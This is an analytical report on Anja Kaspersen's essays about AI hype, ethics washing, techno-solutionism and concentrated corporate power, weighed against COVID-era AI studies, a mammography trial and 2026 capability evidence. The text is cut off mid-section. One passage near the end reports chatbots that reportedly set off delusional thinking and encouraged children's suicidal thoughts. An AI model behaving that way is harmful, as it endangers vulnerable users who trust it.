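# Anja Kaspersen on AI hype, techno-solutionism and concentrated power

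## Anja Kaspersen and the essays that set out her critique

Anja Kaspersen is a former Norwegian diplomat and United Nations disarmament official who now works on artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies at IEEE, an international association of engineers. Between 2021 and 2023 she published a series of short essays on AI, most of them with the ethicist Wendell Wallach or the lawyer Kobi Leins. The essays criticise exaggerated claims about the technology and the concentration of power among those who build and fund it, and call for international oversight.

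### Career

Kaspersen worked in diplomacy and arms control before she turned to AI. As a Norwegian diplomat, she dealt with security policy, ocean governance and regional cooperation, according to the World Economic Forum's 2026 profile *Anja Kaspersen*. At the Forum itself, she was senior director for geopolitics and international security and sat on the executive committee. She then moved to the International Committee of the Red Cross as head of strategic engagement and new technologies, where she led its efforts to understand how AI and cyber capabilities would affect its humanitarian work in armed conflicts.

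She then directed the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and served as Deputy Secretary-General of the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum where states negotiate arms-control treaties. Another profile, the Carnegie Council's *Anja Kaspersen*, lists these posts in the same order, but neither profile gives years for them.

Kaspersen was a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs by July 2021 and still held that title in July 2024. The Council now lists her as a former fellow. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Anja Kaspersen*, an undated profile, names her as both an IEEE director and a Carnegie senior fellow, so the two posts overlapped. CERN's *Kaspersen, Anja*, a biography for a forum at the physics laboratory where she spoke in September 2021, already lists her as a member of two IEEE groups, one of them on AI in the life sciences.

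As of 2026, Kaspersen is IEEE's director for AI, frontier and critical technologies in its Global Markets Development arm. She also sits on INTERPOL's Standing Committee on Ethical Matters and on a UN working group on data governance, advises the Kofi Annan Foundation, and is an executive in residence at New York University.

### The institutions and the co-authors

The Carnegie Council, an independent, nonpartisan nonprofit, published nearly all the relevant texts. Readers often confuse it with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a separate think tank based in Washington.

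Within the Council, Kaspersen and Wallach led the Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative (AIEI), a programme on how AI affects equality. It began in 2020 and has an advisory board with members from more than 20 countries, according to a note to Kaspersen's *"Middleware" and Modalities for the International Governance of AI* (2023). The World Economic Forum credits Kaspersen and Wallach with founding it together, but a biography of Wallach from the Dutch think tank HCSS names him as the founder and her as co-director.

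IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the world's largest technical professional organisation. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, brings engineers together to agree on technical specifications that companies and governments can adopt. The association counts more than 2,360 standards and projects and over 35,000 participants. It also takes part in AI diplomacy, and reports in *IEEE @ 2026 Geneva Digital Week* (2026) that it spoke at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. IEEE, which later employed Kaspersen, helped to write her main governance proposal, and a body that produces standards could gain work and influence from a system that relies on them.

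Wallach is a technology ethicist who founded two computer consulting companies. Carnegie Council's *Wendell Wallach* lists him as emeritus chair of technology and ethics studies at Yale University's bioethics centre. He and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote *Moral Machines*, a book on teaching robots right from wrong. He is also the sole author of *A Dangerous Master*, on keeping technology under human control.

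Leins is an international lawyer who works on digital ethics, disarmament and human rights, according to Circus Bazaar's *Kobi Leins*. Her 2022 book, *New War Technologies and International Law*, covers the legal limits on turning nanomaterials into weapons. When she wrote with Kaspersen, she was a visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, sat on AIEI's advisory board and advised on international AI standards through Standards Australia.

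### The texts

The main texts, in order of publication, are these:

- **November 10, 2021, with Wallach.** *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* (2021) asks why years of discussion about AI ethics have changed so little in practice. Kaspersen and Wallach (2022) brought the same case to the World Economic Forum's website the following January.
- **December 23, 2021, Kaspersen alone.** *Ethics and Fairness in AI* (2021) is her September talk at CERN, on who has influence in a world of spreading AI systems.
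- **June 15, 2022, with Leins.** *Deus ex machina or Diabolus ex machina?*, which the Carnegie Council dates in its list of her work, is an attack on the belief that technology will resolve hard problems as neatly as a film plot.
- **August 18, 2022, with Leins.** *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) concerns the critics and subjects that drop out of public debate.
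- **September 29, 2022, with Wallach.** *Long-termism* (2022) is a warning that concern for the far future can serve the interests of people who profit from AI today.
- **January 24, 2023, with Wallach.** *Now is the Moment for a Systemic Reset* (2023) came two months after the release of ChatGPT and turns on who wins and who loses as AI spreads through the economy.
- **June 5, 2023, with Wallach and Leins.** *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) applies the political theorist Hannah Arendt's ideas about totalitarianism to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.
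- **July 5, 2023, AIEI and IEEE's standards arm.** *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* is a proposal in five parts. Wallach and Kaspersen published an article in its support two days later, as the Carnegie Council records.
- **October 4, 2023, Kaspersen alone.** Her "middleware" essay lists interim steps towards binding global rules, several of which she borrows from arms control.

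The Carnegie Council also lists smaller pieces, including a November 2021 article on seven myths about the "human on the loop", a person who supervises an automated system and can step in. A five-part series, *Mapping AI & Equality*, followed in January and February 2022. In September 2023, AIEI sent the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy a submission on how to organise AI governance.

Kaspersen's essays stop after October 2023. The Council's list of her work for 2024 consists of eight podcast episodes that she hosted, the last on July 31, with guests such as the AI researcher Sara Hooker and the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Her questions show what interests her, but the answers are her guests' own. She recorded one of the episodes, *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson in September 2023. Her critique therefore appears mainly in texts from 2021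 to 2023, and the field has changed very quickly since then.

Kaspersen co-wrote nearly all the critical essays, so it is rarely clear which ideas began with her. The CERN talk and the middleware essay, which carry only her name, are the best guide to her own emphasis. In both she focuses on who controls AI, and in the middleware essay she also discusses what international institutions could do about it.

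The texts are opinion essays and contain no original experiments, surveys or data. Their authors argue from examples, historical parallels and the authority of other thinkers. Kaspersen, Wallach and Leins compare the rush to deploy AI with the sale of leaded petrol, whose makers went on profiting while the lead poisoned people. Kaspersen and Leins compare the state of debate on AI with the silence among bankers before the 2008 crash. Such parallels can show that a pattern has occurred before and might occur again, but not how common it is in AI.

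Some of the factual claims are hard to check. Kaspersen and Leins write that many people in the AI field confide their unease to them but fear for their jobs if they speak openly, and readers have to take this first-hand testimony on trust. Other claims are sweeping. Kaspersen and Wallach state, without giving figures, that all the productivity gains from each automated job now go to the owners of capital.

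Kaspersen also writes as an insider. In their 2022 essay, she and Leins ask who runs and pays for the high-profile events that set the narrative on AI. Kaspersen had helped lead the World Economic Forum, which stages some of the most prominent of these events, so she had seen up close how they work, though the essay does not discuss this connection.

### The argument in four claims

Together, the essays argue that companies and their backers oversell AI, that talk about ethics allows the oversold systems to be adopted, and that a few actors collect the gains and make the decisions. They conclude that independent international oversight is necessary. Most of the essays focus on one or two of these claims and assume the rest.

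The charge of overselling concerns AI hype, or claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. Kaspersen and Wallach called this a well-known problem within AI research. They wrote in 2021 that a system that extrapolates from patterns in data to carry out a narrow task is a long way from understanding the problem behind the task. Buyers who miss the difference use systems in hospitals, courts or hiring before anyone knows how those systems will behave there.

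Hype does more damage when combined with techno-solutionism, which means choosing a technology first and assuming it can fix a social problem, without asking what the problem requires. Kaspersen and Wallach describe decision-makers "blinded by what is on offer". Techno-solutionism can also occur without hype. If a hospital's waiting lists are long because it has too few nurses, buying scheduling software to shorten them is a mistake even if the software performs as the seller promised.

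Kaspersen and her co-authors changed what they meant by overselling as the technology improved. In June 2022, Kaspersen and Leins dismissed many AI products as "corporate snake oil and pixie dust". By January 2023, Kaspersen and Wallach found the past year's progress in generative AI "awe-inspiring", though they denied that ChatGPT understood what its words meant. They now worried less that the product would fail and more that it would impress people into relying on it too much. Five months later, they and Leins objected that generative AI was replacing meaningful and creative work, an objection that is convincing only if the systems can do a fair part of that work.

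Kaspersen and Wallach think that ethics, which ought to catch the problems that hype conceals, often helps to conceal them. They use the term "ethics washing" for creating a reassuring but false impression that someone is dealing with the ethical problems, so that a system can go ahead. A company might, for instance, publish a set of principles and convene a fairness panel that has no power to delay the launch. They want people to consider ethics from the time researchers first conceive a system, to set out what each option would sacrifice, and to keep attending to those losses after the choice.

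Kaspersen and Wallach make a related complaint about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They think the AI research that makes headlines tends to concern these distant dangers, while the harm done by existing systems gets too little attention. They accept that the distant dangers deserve work, and say that many of their colleagues and friends share the concern. They object to how investors and developers can use that concern.

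The claim about power has two parts. The authors argue first that the owners of AI systems capture the financial gains while workers and the public bear most of the costs. They also argue that a small group of companies decides what to build and, by funding research and events, strongly influences what everyone else discusses. This would explain why ethics washing persists, since those with the most to lose from scrutiny help arrange that scrutiny. A reader can accept both parts while rejecting the charge that AI is oversold, because if AI does all that its makers promise, the companies that own it will probably become richer and more powerful than if it disappoints.

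The call for oversight follows from a distrust of both industry and national governments. Kaspersen, Wallach and Leins compare industry-led rules to a fox guarding a henhouse. They argue that AI companies should help to develop safeguards but not dictate which ones are necessary. National legislators are a weak substitute because, in Kaspersen and Wallach's view, they feel political pressure to champion any innovation that promises growth and an edge over other countries. Kaspersen argues in the middleware essay that even a determined government would struggle, because a company that dislikes one country's rules can move its work to a more lenient country, a practice known as forum shopping. Only cooperation between states can prevent this.

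## How overselling and ethics washing put unready AI systems into use

The case for outside oversight rests on an account of how unready AI systems come into use. Kaspersen and her co-authors never lay out this account step by step, but most of it is in two essays. She wrote the first with Wallach in November 2021 and the second, *Deus ex machina or Diabolus ex machina?*, with Leins seven months later.

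### From the sales pitch to the harm

The process starts with an inflated claim. In their essay for the Carnegie Council, Kaspersen and Leins mention a European Parliament document that likened AI to a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. They blame such claims for much of the heavy investment in AI. They also think these claims crowd out information about a product's limits, so buyers hear mostly about what it might do.

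Kaspersen and Wallach, in their 2021 essay for the Carnegie Council, doubt that the people deciding whether to buy a system know enough to judge such a claim. Many systems are excellent at finding correlations but cannot identify causes. For example, a hospital model might rate some patients as low-risk because they tend to survive, when they survive because doctors treat them urgently. A manager who sees only the model's accuracy score would not realise that the rating holds only as long as the urgent treatment continues.

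Such a buyer is likely to start with the tool. Kaspersen called this the "AI pixie dust problem" in her CERN talk, which the Carnegie Council published. She and Leins add that many AI products apply more data and computing power to problems that well-trained staff and better-run organisations could solve more cheaply. They do not name the products or compare the costs.

The system then goes into a critical function, among staff who do not know how to work around its flaws. The usual safeguard is a human supervisor. In *We're failing at the ethics of AI*, their version for the World Economic Forum, Kaspersen and Wallach call it a dangerous illusion that a person "on the loop" can make up for an immature system. Supervisors can correct only the errors they notice in time. At CERN, Kaspersen also doubted that engineers yet know how to make AI systems stop safely when circumstances change, and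 warned that even well-designed systems can still cause trouble if they do not work well together.

The people who suffer the consequences often had no part in the decision. Kaspersen and Leins cite an architect who wished colleagues would stop designing see-through stairs, because people wear skirts. Anyone who had consulted the users would have spotted the problem. Kaspersen and Wallach say that discussions of AI often include vulnerable groups in theory but give them no real power over the outcome.

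Each step is plausible, but the essays do not follow any one product through all of them. The sequence can also break at any point. For example, an oversold tool may fail its pilot, or a buyer who does not understand a system may pick a good one by luck.

### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Kaspersen draws on Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to explain why people believe inflated claims. She and Leins write that he warned in the 1980s of "magical thinking" about technology and thought only people who misunderstood a technology were in awe of it.

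Weizenbaum's concern went back to ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that could hold a typed conversation. As *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains, the program scanned each sentence for keywords and gave priority to higher-ranked ones. It then matched the sentence to a template and rearranged the pieces by a fixed rule. A sentence of the form "I am X" could become "How long have you been X?" whatever X meant, so any understanding came from the user. If the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation. Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats.

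It was very hard to convince some users that they were not typing to a human. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. In 1976 he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

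In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues from the 1966 paper and an unpublished outline that Weizenbaum wanted to study how people interpret and misinterpret machines. According to Smithsonian, he built ELIZA to show what was technically possible. Shrager also denies that ELIZA's users made an abnormal mistake, because people constantly assign meaning to what they encounter and usually correct their errors when it matters. If Shrager is right, educating buyers will help less than Kaspersen hopes, because well-informed buyers assign meaning in the same way.

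Weizenbaum's remedy in 1966 was to explain how programs work. Once someone describes a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". That was true of ELIZA, whose rules were simple, but by 2008 he was complaining that no one could understand the software in everyday use any more.

Weizenbaum came closest to Kaspersen's idea of techno-solutionism in a student newspaper interview, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), where he called the computer "a solution looking for a problem". He said a school should first settle what education is for and which problems are most urgent, and only then ask whether a computer suits any of them. If a child cannot read because he comes to school hungry, a classroom computer lets officials feel that they are helping while the child stays hungry. Weizenbaum thought this would be true even if the computer raised reading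 scores, so his objection also covers tools that work.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed with him about computer therapists. McCarthy wrote that using them would be moral if they cured people, a question clinical trials could settle. Kaspersen's essays draw on both men's standards. She and her co-authors usually object that systems are not ready, and a good trial could answer that objection. But in 2023 she and Wallach also wrote that AI may strip meaning from human life, which no trial could settle.

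### How ethics talk lets a system through

Kaspersen and Wallach say ethics washing creates false reassurance by examining some ethical aspects of a system and ignoring others that are "more fundamental and challenging". Reviewers also tend to start late, at development and deployment, when many of the problems began with the original idea, the research or the design.

A company might check whether its hiring software makes as many errors about women as about men. This is real ethical work, but if no one asked whether the company's past hiring decisions were good examples for the software to learn from, a good result may help sell a system that should not exist in that form.

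Kaspersen gave almost the same definition when she spoke alone at CERN two months before the essay came out, so the definition is one of the few parts of the joint work that readers can trace to her with some confidence. Others had used the term before her.

She and Wallach added two related ideas in the Carnegie Council's *Now is the Moment for a Systemic Reset of AI and Technology* (2023). One, the "governance invisibility cloak", is a guideline that appears to deal with an ethical problem but is written or applied so that people can ignore the problem or get around it. For example, a rule requiring human review of every automated decision would be a cloak if the reviewer had ten seconds per case. Unlike ethics washing, a cloak needs an actual rule that someone can point to.

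The other idea is the social silence, a subject that a group does not discuss. Kaspersen and Leins had already written about it in their August 2022 essay for the Carnegie Council. They borrowed it from the journalist Gillian Tett, who took it from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Tett, who covered finance before the 2008 crash, found that insiders did not talk openly about the risks and that outsiders struggled to gather enough information to see them. Kaspersen and Wallach list job losses, the erosion of privacy and the exclusion of diverse voices among the silences around AI.

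Those are odd examples, since people argue about jobs and privacy in public all the time. The idea applies better to particular events. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane describes the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, where she spoke on a panel. She found the participants diverse and the themes timely, but heard hardly any discussion of corporate power, state surveillance or the military race.

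### Pandemic technology as a test

Kaspersen and Wallach's example of hasty adoption is the response to COVID-19. In 2021 they wrote that governments and health providers had deployed AI and other algorithmic systems on an unprecedented scale, for tasks such as contact tracing. Two studies from that period support different conclusions.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed attempts to diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers posted between January 1 and October 3, 2020. Removing duplicates and irrelevant work left 319, of which only 61 documented their methods well enough for detailed review. None of the models was of potential clinical use.

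The X-ray models had published accuracies of 0.88 to 0.99, but 54 of the 61 papers had a high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or analysis that could distort the results. Some compared adults who had COVID-19 with healthy children, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. Forty-seven tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. One paper claimed an independent test but used images from its own training set.

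According to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, researchers had often taken positive and negative images from separate collections, so a model could learn to recognise the collection instead of the disease. Models trained this way owed most of their performance to such shortcuts and did poorly on images from elsewhere. Even a test on outside data might miss the problem, because the same shortcuts can appear there too.

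This strongly supports the first part of Kaspersen's account. Researchers rushed out systems whose scores were a poor guide to how they would perform in a clinic. The evidence does not show that hospitals then relied on these systems, because Roberts and colleagues reviewed papers, not products in use. The inflated claims also came largely from scientists responding to an emergency, so such claims can arise without commercial marketing.

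Contact tracing went better. The National Health Service (NHS) app for England and Wales used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, and alerted users when a recent contact tested positive. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) studied the app's first three months, from September 24 to the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used it regularly. It sent about 1.7 million alerts, and about 6% of recipients later developed symptoms and tested positive, similar to the rate for contacts traced by hand.

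Wymant and colleagues estimated how many cases the app averted in two ways. They first modelled the effect using the number and timing of alerts, the share of recipients who were infected, and an assumption about how well people kept to quarantine. This gave 284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. They also compared neighbouring districts that had similar case numbers before the launch but different levels of app use, which gave 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. They thought the truth probably lay between the two estimates. About 1.9 million cases occurred in the period.

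No one assigned the app at random, so people in districts with many users may also have been more careful in other ways, which would make the second estimate too high. The first estimate depends on how many people complied with quarantine, and surveys put that share anywhere from 11% to more than 80%. Even so, the lower end of both ranges is large. A later study, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales throughout its first year*, estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths.

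The app is a fair test of Kaspersen and Wallach's claim because they named contact tracing themselves, though it relied little on what most people now call AI. It succeeded partly because its designers began with a defined problem, which was that manual contact tracing was slow and missed many contacts. The evidence also supports two of Kaspersen's concerns. The app ran on a system that Apple and Google had built into their phones, so a public health service depended on two companies, and people in poorer districts used it less.

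The Swedish mammography trial is an example of careful adoption. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI sorted the scans into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and marked suspicious areas.

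The main measure was the rate of cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms.

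The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, the same months in which Kaspersen and her co-authors published most of their warnings about premature use. The researchers published this result in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. A health service that insists on such evidence will avoid tools like the COVID-19 scanners, but its patients may wait years for a tool that works, and in the winter of 2020 it would have had no contact-tracing app.

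### What language models turned out to be able to do

Kaspersen and Wallach also wrote in January 2023 that systems such as ChatGPT "can only give back to us what we have fed to them". They meant that the models regurgitate what people have already thought, which has turned out to be false. In a weaker sense the statement is true of any system that learns, including a person, because its output depends on what went in.

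*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, found with the company's model Claude. No one had been able to prove the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, so the model had no proof in its data to repeat. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) records that Lean's community certified it the next day.

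This also undermines the theory of awe that Kaspersen took from Weizenbaum. Anyone who read ELIZA's rules saw that it produced its replies without understanding. Reading a correct proof closely has no such effect, because the proof is still correct once the reader understands it. Here, the people best able to judge the result had good reason to be impressed.

The progress extends well beyond mathematics. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks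 with answers that METR could check.

The writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that company leaders, whom Kaspersen suspects of hype, had been slightly too optimistic. AI experts had been too cautious, and the public and professional forecasters had underestimated progress the most. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

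Given the proof, a buyer can no longer infer from such models' supposed lack of understanding that they will fail at hard, unfamiliar problems. The proof does not settle whether the models understand their own words, because people disagree about what understanding requires.

Whether companies oversell particular products, or customers misuse them, is a separate question from how capable AI models are. A model that can prove theorems may still be a poor substitute for a counsellor. Smithsonian's account of Weizenbaum describes frequent reports of chatbots setting off delusional thinking, and parents who say that chatbots encouraged their children's suicidal thoughts. It also cites a 2025 study in which 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. These are serious warnings, but individual cases do not show how often harm occurs, and the 72% figure measures only use. If the reports are right,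 the danger comes partly from how well the chatbots converse, which is closer to Weizenbaum's fear of uncritical reliance than to the charge that AI is snake oil.

Birhane wrote in 2025 that AI consumer products often fail to meet their promises, but gave no failure rates. Measuring how often they fail would require comparing what the vendor of each product promised with what the product did in use. The Swedish trial did something similar for mammography, and the product did well.

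### Google's weapons pledge and the value of ethics

In 2018 Google pledged in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons, and in 2025 it removed the pledge. Birhane counts Google among the technology companies that abandoned their public commitments one after another, and concludes that slogans about benefiting humanity were a façade.

Removing the pledge does not by itself prove that it was ethics washing. A company that wanted only the reassurance could have kept the pledge and quietly worked around it, but Google gave up the reassurance in public. Proving ethics washing would require evidence that the pledge never constrained Google, for instance that the company turned down no work because of it. The case better supports a simpler point in Kaspersen's argument, that a company can withdraw its own promise without any outside body's agreement.

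Some critics respond to such episodes by giving up on ethics altogether. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that this is a mistake too. She accepts that companies have used the language of ethics to fend off regulation. But she argues that critics who reduce ethics to company boards and voluntary codes have accepted the companies' version of it, and can no longer use moral philosophy to criticise those companies.

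Edward Harcourt, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) that criticism of AI can hide people's own responsibility for the values and behaviour that the systems embody. Kaspersen had made a similar point at CERN, where she insisted that AI is "human all the way" and does not develop on a path of its own.

She still sees a use for ethics. In 2023, she and Wallach described it as a language for making decisions when information is incomplete and every option has drawbacks. The contact-tracing app is an example. It told people to quarantine, but about 94 of every 100 people it alerted did not go on to report a positive test. Asking them to quarantine was probably justified in the winter of 2020, but it was harder on those who lost wages by staying at home. Wymant and colleagues wrote that quarantine can work only with financial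 support. In Kaspersen and Wallach's view, a government that chooses such an app still owes something to the people it burdens, and sick pay would be an obvious place to start.

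## Whose interests AI narratives serve and who holds the power

According to Kaspersen, unready systems pass scrutiny partly because the people who gain from them have a large say in which questions are asked. In *Can We Code Power Responsibly?* (2023), a Carnegie Council podcast interview with the digital researcher Carl Miller, she said she had been worrying a lot about "who gets to decide". Her joint essays name technology companies, the governments that want them to succeed, and the donors who pay for research on AI's dangers.

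### Companies and governments

Kaspersen told Miller that some technology leaders had assured officials there was "nothing to see here". By her account, the leaders wanted to govern themselves and said policy people would never understand the technology. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had argued much the same in public. He wanted companies to set the guardrails first and governments to build regulation around them later. In their June 2023 essay for the Carnegie Council, Kaspersen, Wallach and Leins quote his remark that "there is no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and attack his lack of humility.

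They shared part of Schmidt's premise, though. Kaspersen and Wallach had written in January that most legislators may not even understand ChatGPT, and the June essay adds that no one, in industry or outside it, fully understands what AI can do. Kaspersen told Miller that policymakers should get good at asking questions. An official doesn't need to know how a system works to ask who tested it and who pays if it fails. But judging the quality of the test takes expertise, and if all the experts work for the company, Schmidt gets his way by default.

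Governments also have reasons to go easy on the industry. Kaspersen asked Miller whether the wish to lead in AI could make countries accept risks they would otherwise refuse, and he thought it could. She also asked whether language models, which few countries can afford to build, might become a tool of "digital colonialism". She says less about military use in these texts, though in January 2023 she and Wallach listed it among the purposes for which people build AI to track and manipulate others.

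By 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, was making the argument from rivalry. He rejects a pause in AI development partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build the technology first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports safety talks with China but also wants to keep export controls. Kaspersen has reason to be wary when a company cites rivalry as a reason to keep building, but the rivalry may still be real.

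### Who gets the gains

In their January 2023 essay for the Carnegie Council, Kaspersen and Wallach contrast AI with past industrial revolutions, when workers shared the gains through better jobs and wages. They write that all the productivity gains from each automated job now go to the owners of capital.

The gains from AI do not all go to the same people. When a firm automates a job, the saving can go to its shareholders as profit, to the remaining staff as higher pay, to customers as lower prices or to the AI supplier as fees. If ten rival accountancy firms adopt the same tool, they will probably undercut one another, and their clients will gain. In the Swedish mammography trial, some of the gain went to the women whose cancers AI helped to find.

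Kaspersen and Wallach also define the owners broadly, as "those of us with stocks and other financial instruments". That includes many workers with pensions, though a small pension is poor compensation for a lost salary. A narrower claim, that the person whose job disappears usually gets little of the gain, would be easier to defend.

To test the broader claim, researchers would have to track labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers as pay. They would need to compare industries that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, because trade and union strength also affect that share. Kaspersen and Wallach do not make this comparison.

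Some in the industry take the worry seriously. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take lower-paid jobs. The proposals suggest that the company expects disruption, but they don't show where the gains have gone so far.

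The January essay also says that an "oligopoly of tech leaders" largely controls the development of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026, which gives an idea of how few people are involved.

These companies do compete hard, and their positions can change. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race and beating OpenAI at its own game. Customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these trail the leaders by months, a gap Sebastian Raschka examines in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A business that can make do with slightly older capabilities need not pay whatever the leaders charge. This limits the leaders' power over prices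 more than their power over how fast the most capable systems advance, and the latter is closer to what Kaspersen means by deciding.

### Who pays for the study of risk

Money also affects which dangers people study. In *Deus ex machina or Diabolus ex machina?*, their June 2022 essay for the Carnegie Council, Kaspersen and Leins write that companies and private philanthropies increasingly define what counts as an AI risk and how soon it matters, with little public scrutiny. They say this happened earlier in nuclear and bioweapons research. They borrow the term "relational inequality" from the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings, who argues that generosity can give donors power over others. For example, a foundation that funds ten studies of runaway AI and none of automated benefit decisions has made a political choice, even if every study is excellent.

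Kaspersen and Leins want a new funding framework but do not describe one. Public funders and the institutions that host critics have priorities too. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded the Carnegie Council with his own money.

Kaspersen and Wallach developed the point three months later in *Long-termism*, also for the Carnegie Council. Long-termism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the top one. The philosopher William MacAskill had just popularised it in his book *What We Owe the Future*.

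The argument for this view rests on the number of people who might one day live. If that number is 800 billion, a hundred times the population in 2022, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save on average 8 billion future lives, as many as were alive that year. Anyone who counts all those lives equally could justify large sacrifices today for a small and uncertain reduction in risk.

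Kaspersen and Wallach test this kind of reasoning on asteroids. They imagine the world spending a quarter of its resources on preventing a strike, with governments requisitioning factories to make missile parts and ordering universities to focus on tracking asteroids. That would be absurd, because a strike may be millions of years away, but they think the world should spend something. So people can agree that the future matters and still disagree about how much to spend on it and who should go without. The amount is even harder to decide for AI, because no one has a record comparable to the one astronomers use to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

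They then ask readers to imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that could do harm soon and might eventually wipe out humanity. Attention to the nearer harm could bring regulation and cut profits. The billionaire therefore pays to promote thinkers who study the distant danger and makes extravagant promises about the distant benefits. The public assumes someone is dealing with the big threat and puts up with the smaller ones.

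Kaspersen and Wallach write that this strategy is "particularly evident" in AI. They say it is no coincidence that institutes working on existential risk get much of their money from billionaires who are also developing AI, but they name no donor or grant. The same funding pattern could arise if some rich people in technology were frightened of what they were building. Kaspersen and Wallach do not doubt that MacAskill and like-minded philosophers mean well, but they object that other people can exploit these philosophers' ideas.

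They were therefore surprised to find long-termism throughout *Our Common Agenda*, a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. He had proposed a "Futures Laboratory" to help governments "enhance long-termism". They feared such harmless-sounding words could justify technologies that widen inequality.

The passages Kaspersen and Wallach quote do not support much alarm. Guterres complains that governments and markets favour immediate gains over long-term human and planetary well-being, which environmentalists have said for decades. They also quote MacAskill's suggestion that the UN could help regulate or slow some areas of AI globally, which the imaginary billionaire would not want to fund.

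Readers sympathetic to effective altruism, the charitable movement from which long-termism grew, disagreed about the essay. Some objected that MacAskill's book does not argue for the strong form of long-termism and that he is open about his moral uncertainty. They added that the UN can work on the present and the future together, as it already does with sustainable development. Others defended Kaspersen and Wallach, arguing that the UN can spend each dollar only once. One cited climate policy, saying that governments fund much of the international effort from their foreign aid budgets.

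The critics are right that the essay blurs the two forms, since it opens by attributing to MacAskill the view that humanity's fate should be "our top moral priority". The defenders' point holds for the weaker form too. Some measures serve both time frames, such as outside testing for both bias and dangerous capabilities, but a research grant usually has to go to one or the other.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

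The billionaire's plan works only if talk of distant danger lowers concern about present harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

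Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

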